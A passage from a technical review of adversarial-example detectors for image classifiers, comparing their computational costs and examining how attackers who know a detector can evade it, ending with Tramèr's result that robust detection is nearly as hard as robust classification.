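Dimension reduction takes the most computation after the network itself, but the complexity formula omits it. The first block alone requires multiplying each of 65,536 numbers by 580 weights. The reduction matrices contain 80 million weights, almost four times as many as the classifier, and take up about 320 megabytes. JTLA adds only 7–10% to the arithmetic but needs several times the memory of the network it protects. The delay may increase by more than 10%, because a processor performs the scattered steps of a graph search less efficiently than large matrix multiplications.

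Once the representations are small, approximate search saves little computation with 5,000 images. It would matter with a million, since an exact search would then take 1.6 billion operations, more than running the network.

Calibration also takes little computation once the images are available. Running 5,000 of them through the network takes about 5.8 trillion operations, whereas computing the distances between all of them takes about 40 billion. Even with 21,000 calibration images, roughly the number required for Magesh and colleagues' guarantee in the earlier example, an exact search would take only 34 million operations per new image, so the main difficulty with such a large set is collecting it.

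### Measured running times

Raghuram and colleagues timed seven detectors on a server with 32 processor cores and four graphics cards. The table gives the average time in minutes for one fold of their cross-validation.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| JTLA with aK-LPE | 2.18 | 5.01 | 0.85 |
| JTLA with Fisher | 2.73 | 6.37 | 0.92 |
| Deep kNN | 11.99 | 23.54 | 1.73 |
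| Mahalanobis | 15.08 | 4.19 | 1.18 |
| LID | 49.74 | 100.80 | 6.96 |
| Odds | 142.94 | 33.60 | 6.79 |

These times cover a whole experiment. In each CIFAR-10 fold, the researchers fitted the detector with 8,000 normal images, then tested it on the other 2,000 and on adversarial images. Dividing the total time by the number of test images would not give the delay for one image, because the total includes fitting.

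The joint version of JTLA was faster than the Fisher version on all three image collections, but the comparison was uneven because the Fisher version also processed layer pairs. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher version therefore needed 36 p-values for each class comparison, whereas aK-LPE needed one joint p-value. The times still differed by only about 25%, probably because both versions must first run the same neighbour searches.

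Raghuram and colleagues didn't time Fisher's rule without the pairs. It should need about as much computation as aK-LPE, or less with sorted lists, going by the operation counts above. An operator could leave the pairs out, since they hardly changed the rule's accuracy. The reported times therefore show that joint estimation need not be slow, but they aren't evidence that it is inherently faster.

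Odds runs many noisy copies of each image through the classifier, so its running time depends mainly on the size of the network. It took over four times as long on CIFAR-10 as on house numbers, even though there were 2.6 times as many house-number images, because the CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-34, is much larger than the house-number network.

The amount of data mattered more for the detectors that search for neighbours at several layers, and all of them took longer on house numbers. Deep kNN searches the same layers as JTLA but without dimension reduction, and took about four to five times as long on both collections. LID, which estimates the local intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances, took longer still because it uses every intermediate layer. Trust was fastest because it examines only one layer, which is reduced to nine numbers on CIFAR-10.

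Tuning took much of Mahalanobis's running time, because the method uses cross-validation at each layer to choose the size of its small correction to the input. This is slow on ResNet-34, but on the smaller house-number network Mahalanobis was faster than either version of JTLA.

### Statistics that need no search

MaSF needs no neighbour search. Haroush and colleagues object that nearest-neighbour detectors must compare every test image with the entire training set at every layer. Their objection applies to an exact search through the training images, whereas JTLA searches approximately through a smaller held-out set. JTLA still has to store a representation of every image in that set, which MaSF does not need to do.

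Haroush and colleagues timed three kinds of statistic on MobileNet-V2, a network designed for devices with little computing power. They used a graphics card, one image of 224 by 224 pixels and all 52 convolutional layers, and averaged the times over 10,000 runs.

| Computation | Time | Relative to the network |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 itself | 12.4 ms | 1 |
| MaSF statistics | 11.6 ms | 0.93 |
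| Mahalanobis distances | 28.7 ms | 2.3 |
| Gram deviations | 393.6 ms | 31.6 |

Even the fastest of these would nearly double the total time if the device computed it after running the network. Haroush and colleagues point out that MaSF needs no large matrix multiplications, so suitable hardware could compute its statistics while the network is running.

The timings leave out MaSF's p-value lookup for each channel and the full Mahalanobis detector's image correction, which requires a backward pass to compute gradients and a second forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so even one correction would add roughly 37 ms. The Mahalanobis timing also includes computing distances to 1,000 classes, so it would probably be lower for a network with ten.

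The Gram deviations take so much computation because a Gram matrix multiplies every channel by every other at each position. For a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions, this takes 4.2 million multiplications, or 42 million for all ten powers. An ordinary convolution with 3 by 3 filters between two such layers takes 38 million, and finding the largest response in every channel takes only about 65,000 comparisons.

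It isn't clear that the Gram matrix is worth the extra computation. Haroush and colleagues built a simplified detector that used only the first power and combined the layers with Fisher's rule. Replacing the Gram matrix with channel maxima raised this detector's average detection rate from 89.3% to 91.7%. The original Gram detector, which uses all the powers, reached 94.9%, so some of the extra computation may help.

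MaSF saves time but can need a lot of memory, because it stores the distribution of every channel for every class. MobileNet-V2 has about 17,000 channels in its convolutional layers. With 1,000 classes and, say, 30 stored quantiles per distribution, the tables would take about 2 gigabytes, compared with 14 megabytes for the network's own weights. With ten classes, they would take 20 megabytes. The number of classes doesn't affect the lookup time, since MaSF reads only the table for the predicted class.

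Memory also limits calibration. Haroush and colleagues could not always load all the calibration data at once, so they computed quantiles for batches of up to 1,000 images per class and averaged them. A batch of 1,000 cannot resolve probabilities below 0.001, so where possible they also kept the 200 largest and 200 smallest values from the whole calibration set to describe the tails better.

### Keeping only some of the channels

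Monitoring only a random sample of channels in each layer reduces both time and memory. The table shows how this sampling affected MaSF over the 18 benchmark cases.

| Channels kept | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 82.4% |
| 25% | 95.8% | 81.4% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| 5% | 94.5% | 78.5% |

Using 10% of the channels cuts the work tenfold in theory. If the time fell in proportion, the MaSF statistics for MobileNet-V2 would take 1.2 ms instead of 11.6 ms. Haroush and colleagues calculated this saving but did not measure it, and the actual saving is probably smaller, because a graphics card takes some time to start each operation, whatever its size. The memory saving is more certain. In the example with 1,000 classes, the tables would shrink from 2 gigabytes to about 200 megabytes.

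Sampling helps the Mahalanobis distance even more, because the size of the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of channels. With a quarter of the channels, the matrix has one sixteenth as many entries and is also easier to estimate from few images. Haroush and colleagues tried this with a detector that converts each layer's distance to a p-value and combines the p-values with Fisher's rule. The average detection rate rose from 86.7% to 88.2%, although they had chosen the sampling rate that worked best.

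### How the joint estimators scale

The amount of computation varies much more among the joint estimators than among the formulas. The table shows how it grows with n, the number of normal vectors, and d, the number of statistics in each vector. Approximate transport also uses M reference vectors.

| Estimator | Preparation | Work per new vector |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | None | n · d |
| aK-LPE, exact search | n² · d | n · d |
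| Simple copula | About n · d | Independent of n |
| Exact transport | n² · d + n³ | n · d |
| Approximate transport | n · M per iteration | M · d |

Counting and aK-LPE need little computation at the sample sizes JTLA uses. With 500 vectors of eight statistics, each method takes about 4,000 basic operations per new vector. Both are weak in many dimensions because they have too little data, which faster computers don't solve.

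A copula can take even less computation, because the detector no longer needs the calibration vectors once it has fitted the distributions. Novello and colleagues found that the simplest copula, which treats the scores as independent and multiplies their distribution functions, worked best for groups of more than two scores. Because this "joint" estimate ignores dependence, it takes only a few multiplications and is in practice another combination formula.

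Exact transport takes a lot of computation to prepare. Matching n calibration vectors to n reference vectors takes about n³ operations, which is 125 million for 500 vectors and 125 billion for 5,000. Splitting the 5,000 vectors into ten classes of 500 and matching each class separately reduces the total to 1.25 billion.

Thurin and colleagues used one part of the calibration data for the matching and another for the ranking. Ndiaye (2025), in *Beyond Uncertainty Sets*, avoids this split by including the new vector in the matching. Done directly, this would mean solving a new matching problem for every input. But for each reference vector j, the detector can compute in advance the lowest cost c_j of matching the calibration vectors to all the other reference vectors. A new vector z then goes to the reference vector u_j that minimises

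c_j + ‖z − u_j‖².

Computing each c_j from scratch would take n + 1 separate matchings, or about n⁴ operations. Ndiaye solves only one matching, which leaves one reference vector free. To free a different one, the calibration vector matched to it must move to another reference vector, which may displace another calibration vector, and so on until one moves to the reference vector that was free at the start. The optimal chain of moves is a shortest path in a graph, and one search finds the paths for all the reference vectors. In tests with 100 to 20,000 calibration vectors, the whole preparation took at most twice as long as a single matching.

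*Multivariate Conformal Prediction using Optimal Transport* (Klein, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) uses an approximation that spreads each vector over several reference vectors instead of assigning it to one. The number of reference vectors can be chosen freely, and the paper uses between 4,096 and 32,768. With 5,000 calibration vectors and 32,768 reference vectors, one iteration takes about 164 million operations, compared with 125 billion for an exact matching.

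For a small calibration set, the approximation may take more computation than exact transport. With 500 vectors, one iteration takes about 16 million operations, so eight iterations take about as many as an exact matching. The approximation also compares each new vector with 32,768 reference vectors instead of about 500. A detector that splits its data by class, as JTLA does, would probably do better with exact transport.

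Klein and colleagues found that using more reference vectors generally gave smaller prediction regions but took longer. Their method was slower than simpler ones. It gave smaller regions on most data sets with up to six outputs, but this advantage disappeared with 14 to 16 outputs.

Extending transport ranks to new vectors can also take a lot of computation. Novello and colleagues first enclosed the calibration vectors in convex hulls, but the computation needed to build these hulls grows faster than exponentially with the number of scores. They therefore switched to averaging the ranks of the five nearest calibration vectors.

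### Detectors that run a model many times

Statistics that require extra runs of a large model take much more computation. Li and colleagues' 2025 test uses twenty answers per question, which take roughly twenty times as much computation to generate as one answer, and calculating the scores then involves comparing up to 190 pairs of answers. Combining the resulting p-values takes almost no computation in comparison, and adding another score of this kind doesn't require generating more answers.

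Zisman and Shaham's 2026 detector of generated images needs at least 18 network runs per image, because each of its six networks must process the original and two noisy copies. Dropping one network would save three runs, while a faster combination rule would save almost no computation.

Novello and colleagues point out that scores can also share a single run of a classifier. Choosing which scores to combine takes further computation, but only once. With 28 scores, there are 24,157 possible groups of up to four. Their stepwise search keeps the three best groups at each size and tries adding every remaining score to each, so it tests only about 260 groups. Once the scores were available, testing all 378 pairs took a few hours on a modern processor.

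## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates for adversarial inputs so far came from attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who also knows the detector can look for an input that fools both, and detectors have often failed against such attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten detectors and concluded that adversarial inputs do not inherently have the properties thought to distinguish them from natural images. Many of the detectors missed adversarial inputs even when the attacker made no attempt to evade detection. Raghuram and colleagues cite this study and a 2020 paper on adaptive attacks by Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that most detectors fail against attackers who know the defence.

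### What the attacker may know

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with limited knowledge has full access to the classifier but knows nothing about the detector, while one with perfect knowledge has full access to both. Raghuram and colleagues consider an attacker in between, who knows every parameter of the network but may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it monitors.

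Other attackers also know less about the classifier. *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) includes an attacker who sees only whether the system raises an alarm. This attacker can send many queries or practise on a substitute model trained on separately collected data.

Perfect knowledge is the strictest assumption about an attacker, since a detector that withstands every attack by a perfectly informed attacker also withstands less informed ones. But an experiment can include only some of the possible attacks. If they fail, the detector may be robust, or the attacks may have been too weak to find the inputs that evade it. A detector's measured detection rate is therefore an upper limit on its detection rate against the best possible attack.

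### Why a valid p-value is not enough

A p-value's guarantee covers only normal inputs. A detector with a 5% false positive rate accepts a region of statistic vectors that contains 95% of the normal ones. The attacker needs only one misclassified input whose vector lies in that region, and calibration doesn't show whether one exists. More calibration data would make the false positive rate more precise, but it would not make the region harder to reach.

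A high detection rate against a fixed attack also doesn't show that a detector resists informed attackers, because they can choose which inputs to send. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the altered images an attack produces, and the attacker can check each image against the detector before sending it. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty images would evade the detector is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

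In the extreme case, an attack makes the statistics of altered inputs indistinguishable from those of normal inputs, so every test on these statistics flags both at the same rate.

The false positive rate for ordinary users stays valid during an attack if the attacker can't tamper with the calibration set. An attacker could still trigger alarms by deliberately sending unusual inputs. Bouferroum and colleagues set this problem aside because an operator can limit the rate of alerts, whereas a missed attack may cause irreversible damage.

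### Do more statistics leave less room?

A common argument for combining statistics is that the attacker must keep all of them normal at once. Bouferroum and colleagues make this case for CITADEL, a system that detects radio jamming of wireless sensors in factories. CITADEL computes three scores: the energy, the Mahalanobis distance, and the change in the classifier's output when a generative model reconstructs the measurement. They argue that a single score would give the attacker a clear target, but that no single change to the input can suppress all three. They also weight the scores equally, because an attacker would target a score that had a larger weight.

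The argument's weakness is that CITADEL mostly doesn't require every score to be normal. It rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the average is too high. Two low scores can therefore offset a high one. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.37, which is less than the average of three scores of 0.4. No score can add more than 1/3 to the average, however extreme the input. CITADEL does raise a separate alarm for extreme values of the reconstruction score, but not for the other two. The attacker can also try to lower the average directly instead of targeting each score separately.

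The three scores also contribute very unequally. CITADEL recognised 97.1% of new kinds of jamming as unfamiliar with all three scores, but only 57.8% with just the energy and Mahalanobis scores. The jamming in these tests was not disguised, but the figures suggest that an attacker who could suppress the reconstruction score would face a much weaker detector, however the scores were weighted.

Adding statistics to a detector can let an attacker shift each one further without raising an alarm. A 5% test on one Gaussian statistic raises an alarm at 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. With 11 statistics and a Bonferroni correction, a p-value raises an alarm only if it is at most 0.05/11, so the threshold for each statistic rises to 2.61 standard deviations.

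The table extends this calculation to other rules, assuming 11 independent Gaussian statistics and a 5% false positive rate. The first two columns of numbers show how many standard deviations above its mean one statistic can rise before triggering an alarm. The last column shows how far all 11 can rise together.

| Rule | One rises, others at their means | One rises, others 1 below their means | All rise equally |
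|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| Simes | 2.61 | 2.61 | 1.64 |
| Fisher | 3.92 | 5.03 | 0.79 |
| Joint p-value | 4.44 | 3.11 | 1.34 |
| Stouffer | 5.46 | 15.46 | 0.50 |

The last column supports using many statistics. If an attack can't avoid raising all 11, Fisher's rule limits the shift to 0.79 standard deviations, about half of what a test on one statistic would allow. But if the attack has to disturb only one statistic, every rule in the table allows a larger shift than a test on that statistic alone. Stouffer's rule is especially weak against an attacker who can make the other statistics look more normal than usual.

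Of these rules, only the joint p-value leaves attackers less room when they lower the other statistics, because it also treats unusually typical vectors as rare. An attacker who knew this could leave those statistics near their means instead. The benefit of combining statistics therefore depends on how freely an attack can move each one, which only experiments can show.

### JTLA's adaptive evaluation

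Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA against the partly informed attacker described above. Their attack targets the classes of an image's nearest neighbours, which JTLA uses to compute its statistics. They designed it for the version of JTLA that combines p-values with Fisher's rule, then used the same altered images to test the five competing detectors and the version of JTLA that uses the joint estimator aK-LPE.

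Both versions of JTLA did better than the other detectors in most cases. But on house numbers, Odds had a higher average precision. When Raghuram and colleagues counted only false positive rates up to 20%, JTLA did better against small changes to the image and Odds against larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector was slightly ahead of aK-LPE by the same measure.

These comparisons put JTLA at a disadvantage, since the attack was not designed to evade Odds or Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis detector was also trained on adversarial examples. The two exceptions therefore don't show that either competitor would withstand an attack designed to evade it.

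On MNIST, the Fisher version of JTLA became much weaker as the changes to the images grew, while the aK-LPE version did better than all the other detectors. Raghuram and colleagues explain that the attack was optimised to fool the Fisher version, and that larger changes are more likely to succeed.

The aK-LPE version was tested on images made to fool the other version of the detector, so the experiment measured how well the attack transfers between them. It isn't evidence that joint p-values resist informed attackers. Because both versions use the same neighbour counts, the attack probably disturbed the statistics of both, but it wasn't designed to keep them in a combination that is common among normal images. A joint p-value can detect an unusual combination even when no single value is high. An attacker targeting aK-LPE would try to avoid such combinations, but Raghuram and colleagues did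 not test an attack of this kind.

Even the attack on the Fisher version wasn't the strictest test, because it targeted neighbour counts summed over all the layers instead of the detector's final score. A direct attack on that score might have succeeded more often.

### Direct attacks on a combined score

Yun and colleagues ran such a test on their own detector, which combines two scores. They hypothesize that an adversarial change grows abnormally at a few layers of the network. The first score uses small auxiliary networks to reconstruct earlier layers from the last one, and it is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second score measures how much the prediction changes under mild transformations of the image, relative to the change in the intermediate layers.

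The detector combines the two scores by converting each to a percentile among normal images, then to a Gaussian score, and adding the squares of the Gaussian scores. If the original scores were independent, this sum would rank inputs the same way as the joint p-value of the Gaussian scores. The experiment is therefore closer than JTLA's to a direct attack on a joint p-value, although the detector doesn't estimate any dependence between the scores.

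Yun and colleagues report robust accuracy. They take the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and count the share for which the attack fails, either because the prediction stays correct or because the detector raises an alarm. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate. Orthogonal-PGD is an existing attack designed to evade detectors. The limit is the largest change the attack can make to any pixel value, as a fraction of the brightness range.

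| Attack | Limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the classifier only | 8/255 | 97.6% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | 75.4% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | 33.7% |
| Direct attack on the combined score | 8/255 | 20.7–23.4% |

The detector stopped nearly all the attacks that ignored it, but almost four fifths of the direct attacks succeeded. A designer who had tried only the first two attacks would have overestimated its security. Robust accuracy also depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. At a 25% false positive rate, it rose to between 44% and 54% against the direct attack, compared with about 19% for two earlier detectors, but few operators could accept rejecting a quarter of their normal images.

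Yun and colleagues also checked whether the attacker's goals conflict, as the argument for using many statistics assumes. For 99.8% of the 1,000 altered images they examined, the small changes that best promote misclassification tended to raise the reconstruction score. The two detection scores did not consistently conflict with each other. Fooling the classifier therefore conflicted with hiding from the detector, but most of the direct attacks still succeeded.

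Robust accuracy rose to about 93% when the researchers paired the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one trained on altered images with their correct labels. Much of this gain may come from the classifier, which is harder to fool even without a detector. The combination also loses an advantage of the detectors discussed so far, which leave the classifier unchanged.

### Training a detector against informed attacks

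In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second network to check the classifier's predictions, rather than adding statistics. This verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the correct class from images designed to mislead both networks. During training, patterns of activation called signatures help produce altered images that resemble the wrong class inside the network. The detector raises an alarm when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's predicted class.

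The evaluation is unusually strict because Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked every detector using its own score. They counted only altered images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class and that stayed within the permitted change of 8/255. The table shows the share of these images that each detector accepted at a false positive rate of about 5%. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

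| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The logistic regression is the clearest evidence that using many measurements is not enough. It uses a weighted sum of activations, and direct attacks evaded it almost every time.

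The Mahalanobis result on CIFAR-10 shows how far an attack can lower a score. The AUROC was 0.55%, so a random altered image scored as more anomalous than a random normal one in only about one comparison in 180. A two-sided or density-based test might have flagged distances this small. But this detector flagged only large distances, so the attacker had no reason to stop at ordinary values. An attacker facing a two-sided test would have a reason to keep the distances within the normal range.

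The verifier did much better, although it still accepted more than half of the altered images. Almost all of its advantage came from training against attacks on both networks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this part of the training raised the share of altered images it accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on normal images but slightly worsened detection.

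The protection did not extend reliably to other kinds of change. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The verifier accepted 95.6% of the resulting images on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on house numbers, but only 37.6% on STL-10. A verifier trained on known attacks, like layer weights learned from them, may therefore fail when later attacks are different.

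### Better results with batches of inputs

The best evidence that combining statistics helps against informed attackers comes from *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of normal ones. One statistic measures how much the two sets differ in the spread of the network's features, and the other measures how much they differ in the features' response to small random noise. The combined test weights the two statistics according to how they vary together on normal images.

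The method sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the images between the two sets and recomputing the statistic. This keeps the false positive rate at 5%, because the division into two sets is arbitrary if all the images are normal.

Zhou and colleagues aimed a separate attack at each of the three tests, using CIFAR-10 images and changes of up to 4/255. The table compares the detection rates for these attacks with those for PGD, which ignores the detector. Every image in the batch is adversarial.

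| Test | PGD, 10 images | Aimed at the test, 10 images | Aimed at the test, 20 images | Aimed at the test, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| Both combined | 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread statistic detected PGD attacks perfectly, while the noise statistic seemed much weaker. When the attacker knew the test, the noise statistic did better than the spread statistic. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can suppress the change in spread fairly easily, but has more trouble making the network's response to noise look normal while still causing misclassification. A designer who chose statistics from the PGD results alone would have kept the more fragile one. The combined test did far better than either statistic alone, as expected from the argument for using many statistics.

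Part of this success comes from testing in batches, where small deviations in many images add up. An attacker who needs to get only one altered image through is harder to detect. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were normal, the combined test detected only 35% of the batches with PGD images, while the spread statistic alone detected 78%. Zhou and colleagues see their method as a complement to detectors that examine one image at a time. An alarm on a batch could prompt a closer inspection, but it doesn't identify the altered images.

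### When evasion requires a visible change

An attack can also fail because the attacker has to change the input too much. Dziedzic and colleagues tested p-DkNN against attackers who knew the detector and found that the images that evaded it were more likely to contain semantically meaningful changes. An attack that gets a cat classified as a dog only by making the picture look like a dog is pointless, but the evasion rate alone does not measure this benefit of the detector.

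The design of p-DkNN gives some reason to expect it. Most of the detectors discussed so far accept an input unless they find evidence that it is abnormal, so an attacker only has to remove that evidence. Because p-DkNN abstains by default, an attacker has to create evidence for the wrong class. It also abstains if the input's layer representations lie too far outside the predicted class's normal region.

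Averaging also works differently in p-DkNN. The detector doubles the average p-value over the layers and accepts only small results. At a 5% level, the average must be below 0.025, so with eight layers the p-values must add up to less than 0.2. A single layer with a p-value above 0.2 therefore prevents acceptance, however small the others are, so here the attacker does have to satisfy every layer to some extent.

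Dziedzic and colleagues fairly describe the result as "some robustness". The result doesn't mean that evasion always requires a visible change. The direct attacks on the other image detectors mostly succeeded with changes of at most 8/255, which usually leave a photograph recognisable as its original class.

Physical limits may also help explain CITADEL's strong results. Bouferroum and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of gradient-based attacks evaded the system, and that the strongest published attack generator for this kind of radio data succeeded less than 5% of the time on average. In their main tests, the attacker could make only changes that a transmitter could physically produce. The attacker also started from a worse position than in image classification, where an altered photograph begins as a normal one. Jamming already disturbs the radio signal, and the attacker has to hide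 that disturbance without ending it. The low evasion rates therefore can't be credited to the three scores alone.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to use. Robust detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag a problem, not recover the correct class.

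Suppose that a classifier with a detector handles a normal image x robustly. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that every image within distance ε of x is either labelled correctly or rejected. Now take an altered image y within distance ε/2 of x. The new classifier sees only y and does the following:

1. It searches all images within distance ε/2 of y until it finds one that the detector accepts.
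2. It outputs the label that the original classifier gives to that image.

The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of y and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image z, but z is also within ε/2 of y, so it is within ε of x. Since the detector accepts z, the label of z must be correct.

Suppose the original classifier mislabels 5% of normal images, the detector rejects another 5%, and an attacker with a limit of 8/255 can defeat the system on a further 10%. The remaining 80% satisfy the conditions of the argument, so the new classifier labels at least 80% of images correctly under any change of up to 4/255.

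The search would take far too long to run in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of up to 4/255 allows up to nine brightness levels for each, so there are up to 9^3,072 images to check. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. A claim of robust detection therefore implies that the same data are enough for robust classification, given unlimited computing time.

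Tramèr uses this result to check whether published claims are plausible. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the best ones known. Many detectors have failed against informed attackers, so the attacks in the original evaluations were probably too weak.

The theorem doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. A fast robust detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were slow, and the halved distance leaves some gap between the two problems. A high detection rate against one fixed attack is consistent with the theorem, as long as nobody presents it as robustness to every attack within the limit. The theorem doesn't cover OOD inputs, which need not be close to any normal image, or tests that raise an alarm for a whole batch.

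For detectors that examine one input at a time, the proof uses only the decision to accept or reject, so it holds whether that decision comes from one statistic, Fisher's rule or a joint p-value. A new way of combining statistics may improve robustness, but a claim that it stops nearly all small adversarial changes needs the same strength of evidence as a claim to have built a robust classifier.
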